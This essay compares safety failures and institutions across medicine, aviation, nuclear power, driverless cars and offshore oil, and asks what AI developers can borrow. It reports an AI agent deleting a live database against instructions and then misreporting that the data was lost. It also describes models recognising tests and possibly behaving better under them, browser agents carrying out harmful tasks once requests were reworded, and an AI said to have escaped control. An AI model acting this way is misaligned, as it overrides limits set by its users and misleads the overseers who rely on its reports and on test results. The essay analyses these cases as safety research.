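The Therac-25 was a Canadian machine that treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave at least six patients massive overdoses of radiation, and several died. To produce X-rays, the machine fired a strong electron beam at a metal target. If an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry to electrons within about eight seconds, the software could leave the beam at full strength with no target in its path.

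Some of the Therac-25's software came from an earlier model, the Therac-20. The Therac-20 had the same error, but it also had separate circuits that cut off the beam when the settings did not match. When the error occurred, a fuse blew and nobody was hurt. The designers of the Therac-25 removed the circuits and relied on the software. Their 1983 safety analysis put the chance that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, and left out any remaining programming errors on the grounds that the software had been tested extensively. The designers treated years of safe treatment with the Therac-20 as evidence about the software alone, although the circuits had also protected patients.

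Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published a detailed account of the accidents in 1993, and it became a standard case in software courses. Three years later, Europe's first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up less than a minute after launch. Its engineers had reused guidance software from the slower Ariane 4, and one of the new rocket's speed readings was too large for the space the software set aside for it. The backup computer ran the same software and had failed in the same way.

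Boeing had both examples to learn from when it developed the 737 MAX. The aircraft's new engines affected how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing reassured regulators by pointing to the system's successful use on the KC-46, a military tanker. But the tanker's version compared two sensors, and a pilot could override it by pulling back on the controls. On the MAX, MCAS relied on a single sensor, could act repeatedly and did not stop when the pilot pulled back. Pilots' manuals did not mention it. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died.

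In all three cases, the earlier record was genuine, and somebody could have listed what had changed. Any reviewer could usefully ask which parts of the old system kept the software safe and whether the new system still has them.

AI developers constantly have to judge whether a model that behaves safely in one setting will do so in another, because they put the same model into chat services, coding tools and agents that control a browser. *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in conversation also refuse them when operating a browser, and found that they often did not. When people reworded the requests to get round refusals, agents built on two OpenAI models attempted 98 and 63 of 100 harmful tasks. Developers have since replaced both models, and newer ones may do better, but a good record in conversation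 was a poor guide to how those two would behave as agents.

### What Cruise left out

The Therac-25 case also shows how much harm a company can do by not passing on what it knows. After a patient in Texas received an overdose in March 1986, the manufacturer's engineers said they knew of no earlier overdoses, although the company had investigated one in Ontario the previous summer. Three weeks after the Texas overdose, the same machine gave another patient a fatal dose.

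Cruise, a driverless-car company owned by General Motors, withheld part of what happened in a crash in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped, but its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

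Cruise told journalists and officials about the other driver and the first impact. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to show regulators the full video the day after the crash, but that internet problems probably kept some regulators from seeing the dragging. Employees who knew about the dragging did not mention it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its technology and that its cars were unsafe. Within two months the chief executive had resigned and Cruise had cut about a quarter of its staff. In 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report with federal investigators, and General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on the company, stopped funding its robotaxis.

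Cruise had a recent warning from another field. In 2016 Uber hid the theft of data on 57 million people and paid the hackers $100,000. It later paid American states $148 million. A jury convicted its former security chief in October 2022, a year before the Cruise accident.

It is less certain that concealment damaged Cruise more than the accident did. The human driver had caused the first impact, so an open account would have put much of the blame on that driver. But the suspension might well have come anyway, because a car that drags an injured person has a serious fault. Cruise's cars had also got in the way of fire engines before the accident, and General Motors said it was giving up robotaxis because of the time, cost and competition involved.

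### Waymo's record in 2026

Waymo now provides the best evidence on whether driverless cars are safe. Waymo calculated that over 270 million miles, up to the end of June 2026, its cars had 841 fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had. This was a reduction of 82 per cent, which implies about 185 such crashes instead of 1,026. It also reported 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death.

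An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, gives similar results. Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police than human drivers did, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes (IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026)). The reduction ranged from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco, except in Austin, where Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, though the sample was small (Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026)).

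These figures apply only to the driving Waymo has done so far. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) have pointed out that the cars keep to city roads the company has already mapped. An earlier edition of Waymo's figures used human crash rates for surface streets, which leave out freeways. Deaths are also too rare for a firm comparison. American drivers have roughly 1.25 fatalities per 100 million miles, so about three or four would be normal over the distance Waymo has covered.

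Waymo's main trouble in 2026 was on freeways, where it had begun carrying passengers only the previous November. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, describes what happened. In April, cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into construction zones six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving, made some changes and lifted the restriction. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled all 3,871 cars capable of driverless freeway travel. It updated their software and began returning to freeways on 25 June. The recall was Waymo's sixth, after others involving flooded roads and stopped school buses, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*.

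The software update did not fully solve the problem. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo said nobody had been hurt on Route 101. It then stopped freeway rides in every city that had them, although the order covered only California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

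The regulator restricted Waymo even though it had reported its failures, but the restriction was much narrower than the one on Cruise, which had lost its permits for driverless service altogether. This is consistent with the idea that openness limits the damage. A more obvious difference between the two cases is that Cruise's car had badly injured someone.

Openness also has limited use if nobody can analyse what companies disclose. To compare the cars with human drivers, the insurers' researchers had to classify written descriptions of crashes. Their study, *Rise of the machines*, calls this method unsustainable as the number of incidents grows.

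When an AI agent fails, the company may not know what happened. In July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted an investor's live database during a test project, despite instructions to change nothing. It then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive apologised publicly within days and said the company would keep test databases separate from live ones. Replit raised $250 million from investors that September, so prompt disclosure evidently did not ruin it. But this was a mild case, because the data was recoverable, and it cannot show what would happen after a serious one. The incident does suggest that companies need records of an agent's actions that don't depend on the agent's own account.

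### Four ways in which AI is different

One objection to these comparisons is that a frontier AI model is a different kind of thing from an autopilot. Engineers eventually found and could explain the error in the Therac-25's code. An AI model learns its behaviour, so there may be no single error to find, and training it to avoid one failure may leave closely related ones. Driverless cars also depend heavily on learned software, and Waymo's repeated trouble with construction zones may be an example of this problem.

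Models can also often distinguish tests from real use. Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts of both and asked which were which. The best model scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect answers score 1, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results will overstate how well it behaves in real use.

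Volkswagen deliberately programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which researchers discovered by measuring emissions during ordinary driving. An AI system could learn to behave differently under test without anyone programming it to. Developers can also check its behaviour in real use, but only where the possible harm is tolerable, so they cannot use this method to check for the failure that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, which is human extinction.

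AI abilities also change quickly, and the 737 MAX changed far less during its certification. METR, a research group that tests AI models, estimates how long a software task can be, measured by the time a skilled person needs, for a model to complete it half the time. In March 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, new models at the end of a 14-month safety review could handle tasks four times as long as the models available at the start.

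Finally, nobody has agreed on how often an AI agent may fail, or on what to count. Waymo can count miles and injuries, but an agent's work has no equivalent of a mile. Testing alone also cannot easily show that serious failures are rare. If a system has no failures in n independent trials, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that an agent does serious harm less than once in a million tasks would therefore take about three million trials without a failure, all of them typical of real use. If the developer then released a new model, much of that evidence would be out of date.

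Aviation has a similar difficulty. Regulators expect an aircraft system to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours, and no manufacturer can test for that long. Engineers instead rely on the known failure rates of parts and on backup systems that fail independently. AI developers don't have known failure rates, and they have little reason to assume that backups would fail independently, because two copies of a model may make the same mistake, as the two computers on Ariane 5 did.

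### What the nuclear comparison can offer

Researchers have had a similar argument about AI and nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Inspectors can look for uranium, but software is much harder to monitor. Governments controlled early nuclear technology, while private companies lead in AI. There is also no agreement on the dangers of AI like the one on nuclear weapons that followed the bombing of Hiroshima.

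Hatz argues that comparisons can be useful despite such differences, and sometimes because of them. For example, many writers have proposed an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Some of them worked out why inspections would be harder for software, and so suggested monitoring the advanced chips that AI needs instead. Other works draw on nuclear power regulation to recommend that developers prove in advance that risks are below a set limit, and decide beforehand which events they will report.

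This is a reasonable defence of the analogy as a way of thinking, but it does not show that any of the borrowed ideas would make AI safer. Hatz also included only works that made recommendations for AI, so a writer who concluded that nuclear history had nothing to offer would probably have been left out. Most of the works deal with weapons, treaties and rivalry between states, which have little to do with how accidents happen. Hatz adds that AI is developing so fast that the most relevant comparison may change before researchers finish studying it.

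### Looking for hazards without failure rates

Leveson, who helped document the Therac-25 accidents, later developed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that avoids some of the difficulties with AI. Engineers use it in aviation, rail and defence. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied it to an AI company that uses an agent for its own research.

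Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, including managers and software, and what information each controller receives. For every command in the diagram, they ask four questions about how it could be unsafe. Lastly, they work out why each unsafe command might happen. The table applies the four questions to two invented examples based partly on the Uber and Replit cases.

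| How a command can be unsafe | Emergency braking in a driverless car | Stopping an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The software misjudges a pedestrian's path and does not brake | The supervisor does not notice that the agent is deleting data |
| Giving it causes harm | The car brakes for a plastic bag and the car behind hits it | The supervisor stops the agent halfway through moving a database |
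| It comes at the wrong time | The software waits a second in case of a false alarm | The supervisor acts after the agent has sent the data |
| It lasts too long or not long enough | The car releases the brakes before it has stopped | The agent restarts before anyone has fixed the fault |

STPA does not require analysts to know how often a part fails, or even to assume that one has failed. Uber's one-second delay worked as designed, and so did the Cruise car's pull-over manoeuvre once the software had misread the collision. Analysts can also treat a model as a component that might do almost anything, which lets them plan for harmful behaviour without explaining its cause.

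Mylius found possible causes of harm that an existing safety case outline for the same situation had not spelled out, including pressure to finish research, security staff without enough authority and a person the agent might persuade. This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak, because the outline was never meant to be complete and, as Mylius accepts, other systematic methods might have found the same causes. Google has reported a more practical trial, in which two engineers found faults while working part-time for five months. They judged in hindsight that fixing these faults would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

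STPA helps less with the other differences. If a model behaves well only during tests, the people in charge get wrong information, and a diagram cannot correct it, though analysts can mark which decisions depend on it. They also have to revise the analysis whenever a new model can do something the old one could not. STPA lists dangers but does not estimate how likely they are, so a company still has to decide which ones to spend money on.

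### Which lessons survive

The lesson about supervision applies best to AI, because it concerns people's attention and skill, which have not changed. AI may make it more important, because a pilot can at least see that an aircraft is descending, but a supervisor may have to read thousands of lines of code to find out what an agent has done. One solution is to remove the supervisor, as Waymo did with the driver, but that works only if the system can bring itself to a safe stop. Another is to have a second AI do the monitoring, but that raises Bainbridge's question of who notices when the alarm fails.

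Researchers could test whether this lesson applies to AI agents by secretly planting errors in the agents' work over a year. Bainbridge warned that making a computer fail more often would destroy operators' trust in it, but airport security deals with this problem by adding fake weapons to X-ray images and telling screeners afterwards which ones were fake. The lesson would not apply to people supervising a very reliable agent if they caught as many planted errors at the end of the year as at the beginning and could still do the work themselves.

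The lesson that reused software may not be safe in a new setting also applies to AI, and probably matters more there than in aircraft. Boeing moved MCAS from one aircraft to another, whereas thousands of companies can connect the same model to tools its developer has never seen. The lesson would no longer hold if tests in one setting reliably predicted behaviour in others. Researchers could check this by measuring how often many different models do harm in conversation, then measuring it again after giving the same models new tools and permissions. If the first results closely predicted the second, even for models released after the researchers had made their predictions, a model's good record in one setting would deserve much more trust in another.

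The evidence is weakest for the lesson that openness serves a company's own interests. We know about Cruise and Uber because they were found out, so the comparison leaves out companies that successfully hid an incident. A fairer test would use incidents revealed in other ways, such as through court records or leaked documents, and compare companies that had reported similar incidents with those that had not. If the companies that stayed silent usually lost less money and faced fewer restrictions, then openness would not serve a company's interests, and regulators would have to require it because the rest of the field would still need the information, as the second patient in Texas did.

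## Institutions that carry lessons between organisations and fields

Before the accident at Three Mile Island, several engineers understood the danger, but it was nobody's job to tell the plant's operators. In some industries that job now belongs to companies that inspect one another, independent investigators, confidential reporting offices or insurers. Some regulators also make each operator write a safety case. Most of these arrangements began after an accident in the field that uses them, but a few came earlier.

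### Hostages of each other

In December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island, American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's nuclear plants. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the national commission's report on the Deepwater Horizon spill, describes how INPO worked in 2010. It inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20. A third of the team were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that inspection only. They studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site and took another week or two to settle their findings.

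INPO graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5, which meant a shutdown. It kept the grades from the public, but once a year, in a private room, its president revealed them to the chief executives of all 26 companies. Any chief executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. One said this got "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer".

Plants with top grades also pay less for property insurance. Their owners insure them through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, whose staff may look at the grades but not copy them. No company had left INPO by 2010. One that did would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably risk losing its cover.

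The political scientist Joseph Rees explained the companies' cooperation in a 1994 book, *Hostages of Each Other*. An accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, so each company had a stake in how the others ran their reactors. They had shared this interest before 1979 too, but acted on it only after an accident made it clear to them. Industry officials told Rees that until then each company had behaved like an "island unto itself".

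Peer pressure also needed a regulator's backing. INPO's inspectors began complaining in December 1984 about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some workers were sleeping on the job, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) didn't order a shutdown until more than two years later. In 1988 an INPO panel criticised the owner's recovery plan so harshly that several executives lost their jobs.

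American reactors have far fewer emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites a 1998 model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that attributes part of the decline to INPO. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, called INPO's reviews "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But regulation and equipment also improved over the same years, and INPO did not prevent the corrosion at Davis-Besse. The Union of Concerned Scientists has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too gently and asked whether it can be impartial when the industry funds it. Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict INPO is, because its grades are secret.

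INPO may now be losing influence over new companies. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's supplier programme. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit, partly because INPO's methods might not suit small reactors. Meanwhile, the NRC plans fewer inspections of existing plants, which Nieh has defended by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If that culture depends partly on INPO, the government is relying more on a voluntary body just as some new companies are staying out of it.

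### An offshore version

The Deepwater Horizon commission wanted the oil industry to create a body like INPO, but separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), which lobbies for the industry and writes its safety standards. Industry officials had told the commission that API's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator".

In March 2011 the API created the Center for Offshore Safety as one of its own units. According to *Organizational Responses of Transnational Private Regulators after Major Accidents* (2023), the API approves the centre's board members and annual plans, and reviews its publications. Since 2013 the federal regulator has required offshore operators to hire outside auditors to check their safety management systems, and has given the centre the formal role of accrediting those auditors. The API, which had fought for years to keep such systems voluntary,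 had more influence over safety after the disaster than before it.

Estimates of the centre's reach depend on the measure used. In March 2021 it had 18 members, including 11 of about 60 operators. An article in World Oil (2022) put its coverage at about 75 per cent of the offshore industry by hours worked. Both figures could be right, because the largest companies employ most of the workers and the centre had changed its membership rules in between. Its director said in Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety* that essentially every audit had used its methods. This is evidence that the centre has influence, but it does not show that accidents have fallen.

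The chemical industry's voluntary programme, Responsible Care, began in Canada in 1985 after Bhopal. Andrew King and Michael Lenox reported in 2000 that its American members had improved their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies. The programme did not require outside inspection at the time, so a company could benefit from its reputation without doing much to earn it.

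### Investigators and confessions in aviation

Aviation accident investigation is one of the few institutions for passing on lessons that began almost as early as the field itself. In 1926, when American airlines had barely begun to carry passengers, Congress required the government to investigate crashes of civil aircraft and publish the causes. In 1934, Congress gave investigators the power to demand documents and barred people from using their reports in lawsuits over the same accident.

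The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* explains that the board began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation. Congress made the board independent in 1974 so that it could criticise the department's rules.

The NTSB needs help from the companies it investigates because they often know the aircraft best. It invites manufacturers and airlines to supply experts, but excludes anyone who holds a legal position or represents insurers or people claiming damages. The law firm Alan Armstrong Law points out that lawyers may use the investigators' factual reports in court, but the bar on using the board's own reports still applies. A company can therefore help establish a cause without the board's conclusion being used against it in court. Manufacturers have an obvious reason to steer attention away from their own designs,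 but RAND's *Safety in the Skies* concluded that the arrangement usually works well despite such conflicts of interest.

The US National Transportation Safety Board cannot order anyone to act on its findings. It made 50 recommendations after an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. Nearly two years after the collision, Congress had agreed to require civilian aircraft to carry equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are, but was still negotiating over military aircraft (Funk (2026), in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*).

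Investigators learn from crashes, but aviation also needed a way to learn from mistakes that ended safely. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain after its crew and a controller misunderstood each other, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain, according to NASA (2021). The pilots told their company, which had no system for warning other airlines. United also reported the incident to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which did not know what to do with the information, according to *Secret is safe*, an article from AOPA, an American pilots' association.

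Pilots had good reason not to confess mistakes to the FAA, which could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore paid NASA, which had no power to punish them, to run a confidential reporting system. According to NASA's *CALLBACK*, the system opened on 15 April 1976. Its staff remove details that could identify the people involved. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty even if the FAA learns of it some other way, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

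NASA describes the crash as the trigger for the system, although people had spent many years building support for the idea. Britain was slightly ahead, as its regulator proposed compulsory incident reporting in October 1972, according to Aerossurance's *NASA ASRS at 40 and the Continued Challenge of Timeliness*. Four months earlier, an airliner had crashed at Staines, near London, killing 118 people.

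A field can also employ people to read other fields' reports. Britain's Rail Safety and Standards Board, which the rail industry set up in 2003 after the Ladbroke Grove inquiry, produced a summary of the Deepwater Horizon report. The summary, Morse's *BP Deepwater Horizon*, puts questions for railways beside the findings, such as how well the industry anticipates major shocks. This brings the lessons to rail companies, but they still have to decide whether to act on them.

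### Anaesthetists borrow from airmen

Anaesthesia, like surgery with its checklists, borrowed a method from aviation rather than a lesson from a particular crash. During the Second World War the psychologist John Flanagan and colleagues asked American airmen to describe specific occasions when someone's actions had helped or endangered a mission, then looked for patterns. In the 1970s Jeffrey Cooper, an engineer at Massachusetts General Hospital, adapted this "critical incident technique" for the operating theatre.

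Cooper's team interviewed 47 anaesthetists and trainees about preventable errors and equipment failures that had harmed a patient or could have. Their 1978 paper analysed 359 incidents, of which human error accounted for 82 per cent and outright equipment failure for 14 per cent. Breathing tubes came loose, and people changed the flow of a gas by accident or picked up the wrong syringe. The method suited a specialty in which deaths were too rare for any one hospital to learn much from them.

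Insurers supplied some of the pressure to change. Anaesthetists were about 3 per cent of the doctors covered by the Harvard teaching hospitals' insurer but accounted for about 12 per cent of its claim payments. In 1985 the hospitals began requiring an anaesthetist to stay in the room throughout and to monitor the patient's breathing and circulation continuously. The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted similar standards the next year. It also persuaded insurers to open their files on settled claims, and researchers found that many of the worst injuries began with a breathing problem that better monitoring might have caught.

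The effect on deaths is harder to establish. John Eichhorn reviewed operations on relatively healthy patients at the Harvard hospitals. Anaesthesia had caused ten serious accidents in some 757,000 operations before the new rules, and one in the 244,000 afterwards. The rate fell by about two-thirds, but if the rules had made no difference, chance would still have produced a result at least this good about one time in five.

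In 1999 the Institute of Medicine reported that deaths from anaesthesia had fallen from about one in 5,000 operations to one in 200,000 or 300,000. Robert Lagasse, an anaesthetist, disputed this in 2002 after finding a rate of about one in 13,000 at the hospitals he studied. Some of the gap comes from differences in how sick the patients were and how reviewers decided the cause of death. Daniel Bainbridge and colleagues later analysed 87 studies from many countries and estimated that anaesthesia alone caused 357 deaths per million before the 1970s, 52 in the 1970s and 1980s, and 34 after that. Their estimates support a large improvement, but much of it probably came before the monitoring standards.

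A Danish trial of about 20,000 patients tested one of the new devices, the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood. Staff who had it noticed far more episodes of low oxygen, but their patients did not have significantly fewer complications. The trial was much too small to measure an effect on deaths, since a death rate of 52 per million would mean about one death among 20,000 patients.

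Anaesthesia had been killing patients since the 1840s, so this is not a case of a field learning before its first accident. But Cooper's method needed only people who remembered their mistakes and were willing to describe them, and people also make plenty of mistakes in fields that have not had a disaster.

### Insurers as inspectors

Insurers can carry lessons across fields because one insurer may cover many industries. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866, a year after boilers exploded on the steamboat *Sultana* and killed more than a thousand people on the Mississippi. Its founders had been discussing the idea since 1857. The company spent much of its income inspecting the boilers it insured, because it had to pay if one blew up. An inspector who found a weak seam in a textile mill's boiler could look for the same fault at a sawmill.

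Insurance can reward a careful company before it has an accident. Zachariah Allen, a mill owner in Rhode Island, fitted his mill with better fire protection and asked for a lower premium. His insurer refused, so in 1835 he helped found a mutual company that would insure only well-protected mills.

Insurance carries lessons less well when a catastrophe could cost more than the insurer would ever have to pay. In 1957 private insurers would cover an American reactor for only $60 million, less than a hundredth of the worst-case property damage estimated in that year's WASH-740 study. Congress covered part of the difference with $500 million of public money and limited the industry's liability. Insurers therefore had no financial reason to care how far the damage from an accident might exceed $60 million.

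### The safety case and the accidents before it

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of the safety case to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, long before Piper Alpha brought it to offshore oil. The table gives dates for several later users, all British except the last.

| Field | Safety case introduced | Earlier accident in the field |
|---|---|---|
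| Nuclear power | 1965 | Windscale fire, 1957, at a military reactor |
| Chemical plants | 1984 | Flixborough, 1974, 28 deaths |
| Offshore oil | 1992 | Piper Alpha, 1988 |
| Railways | 1994 | Clapham Junction, 1988, 35 deaths; privatisation was a more direct reason |
| Clinical software | 2009 | None on this scale |
| High-rise housing | 2022 | Grenfell Tower fire, 2017, 72 deaths |
| Driverless cars (voluntary US standard) | 2020 | Uber's test-car crash, 2018, one death |

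Most of these fields had already suffered a major accident of their own, even though they could have borrowed the technique from nuclear power all along. Nuclear power is a borderline case, because no British civil power station had had a fire like Windscale's. Clinical software and driverless cars are the clearest exceptions. Both are young, software-based fields whose engineers could copy an existing practice, which is mildly encouraging for AI.

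A safety case is also easy to do badly, and safety engineers call the result "paper safety". The Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod aircraft before one of them was lost in 2006 with 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft.

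Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers risk repeating the mistake. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they begin to design a system and revise it until the system retires. Most AI safety cases focus on whether to release a finished model, and argue that the model is safe because tests have not found an unacceptable danger. An aircraft is safe because of many earlier engineering decisions, not just because it did not crash on its test flights. The criticism is fair, but AI developers would find the older method hard to follow because they do not design most of a model's behaviour directly.

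### Proposals for AI in 2026

In October 2026, Akhil Bhardwaj applied Rees's idea to AI in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. He thinks that government regulation remains essential, but that AI companies may need to regulate themselves sooner, as the nuclear companies did, before they lose their credibility in an accident. As a warning, he cites an AI that escaped its developer's control and hacked a government healthcare website in Australia. The think tank CNAS (2025) had similarly argued that one large AI disaster could set back the whole field, much as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power.

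Bhardwaj also says that if one AI company pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel they have to follow. This pressure works against self-regulation because it gives companies a reason to copy the most reckless among them, whereas a shared reputation gives them a reason to restrain it. Nuclear companies in 1979 mostly had their own regions and did not compete for customers, so they could lend each other experts with little commercial risk. AI companies do compete, and an inspector on loan from a rival would see the work they compete over.

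The companies have promised something weaker than INPO. On 29 September 2026 several of them agreed to a White House accord that commits them to internal controls, outside audits and board supervision. Steinbock objects in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) that nobody can effectively enforce it. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concluded that the accord would need binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it. A precedent in finance supports them. From 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme, which the commission's chairman called "fundamentally flawed" when he ended it in 2008.

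Critics of self-regulation also fear that companies will use safety to gain power. Matt Stoller's *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026) argues that letting AI's builders decide how they are governed is the more immediate danger, and that courts could manage the risks by applying ordinary negligence and fraud law. In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, Doctorow (2026) suspects that the largest companies want the government to exempt them from antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree not to compete. The API's control of the offshore centre shows that capture is a realistic worry. But negligence law usually applies after somebody has been hurt, so it cannot replace inspection.

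Other proposals would give the work to the government. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reported in September that experts wanted a new federal agency to investigate incidents in which AI systems had escaped their developers' control. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) urged the government to look for systemic failures, with a view to regulation. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that members of both parties proposed such a board in November.

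In 2022 the United States set up a weaker version of such a board, the Cyber Safety Review Board, to study major computer break-ins. It was modelled partly on the NTSB, but it could not compel anyone to give evidence, and some of its members worked for technology companies. It still published a report in 2024 that severely criticised Microsoft's security. In January 2025 the government dismissed all its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. An AI board would be harder to disband if Congress created it by law, and would learn more if it could demand records.

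### What could work before a disaster

Investigation looks the most promising, because aviation adopted it so early and AI has already had incidents worth investigating. Secrecy is a manageable obstacle, since investigators could see a company's records in confidence and publish the cause of an incident without publishing how to build the model. They would have to investigate near misses as well as accidents, or they would have little to investigate before the disaster they were meant to prevent.

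Confidential reporting for AI would be cheap and would not need a disaster either, but anonymity would be harder to provide than in aviation. Removing the airport's name from a report can hide one pilot among many thousands. There are only a few frontier AI developers, and a detailed report about an unreleased model might identify both the company and the small team that knew about the problem. Legal protection against dismissal would therefore matter more for AI staff than removing names.

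Insurers are less likely to lead because they have few past claims from which to price a serious AI accident. In late 2025, some American insurers sought permission to exclude AI from business policies. A law requiring developers to carry insurance might give insurers a reason to inspect them, but only to prevent losses up to the amount insured. Regulators could require safety cases at any time, provided they had staff able to challenge those cases.

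Peer review is the hardest to start early, because rivals must believe in a shared danger strongly enough to let one another inspect their operations. Antitrust law need not prevent it. The Deepwater Horizon commission thought oil executives would need assurances that cooperating on safety would not expose them to antitrust claims, and in 2015 Congress gave companies an antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats. A similar exemption for AI could cover incident reports and inspection findings, but not prices or release dates. An agreement to slow development together would need separate permission and much closer public supervision.

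## What AI developers have absorbed so far

Without waiting for new laws or agencies, frontier developers have borrowed several safety practices from older fields, mainly safety levels, safety cases, outside audits and incident reports. In each case they copied the method but mostly left out the outsider who could refuse permission.

| Practice and where it came from | What developers copied | What they left out | Can it stop a release? |
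|---|---|---|---|
| Safety levels, from biology laboratories | Stricter precautions for more dangerous models | Approval by a committee with outside members | Only if the company follows its own policy |
| Safety cases, from nuclear power and offshore oil | A written argument with evidence for each claim | A regulator who must accept the argument first | Only if the company's own managers reject it |
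| Outside audits, from nuclear power and other industries | Independent experts who see internal records | Grades that affect insurance, and a regulator's backing | No |
| Incident reports, from aviation and medicine | Investigations and warnings to other companies | A neutral office to collect reports, and legal protection for people who make them | No |

### The borrowed practices

Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Levels in 2023, modelling them loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. A higher level requires tighter security and stronger barriers to misuse. Matching precautions to the danger lets most work continue, as it did for genetic engineering after Asilomar. But an American laboratory with federal funding needs approval from a biosafety committee with at least two outside members before starting many kinds of recombinant DNA experiments. Anthropic,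 by contrast, decides for itself which level a model needs, and it can test a model only after training it.

By mid-2025 Anthropic had promised to tell the US government when a model needed more than the second level of protection, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). This notice gives officials information but no veto. In 2023 Anthropic had also promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, but it dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one company would achieve little while its rivals carried on.

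In October 2025 Anthropic tried out something close to a safety case. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the risk of its models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. They published the report with reviews by colleagues and by METR. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment, meaning AI behaviour or goals that conflict with what the developer intended. It sets out the argument as eight numbered claims, then lists ways they could be wrong.

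ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed that its filters against chemical and biological misuse had had a gap for eleven months. But the company's report covered February to July and came out in mid-August, when customers were already using some of the models. By contrast, an offshore platform in Britain cannot operate until the regulator has accepted its safety case.

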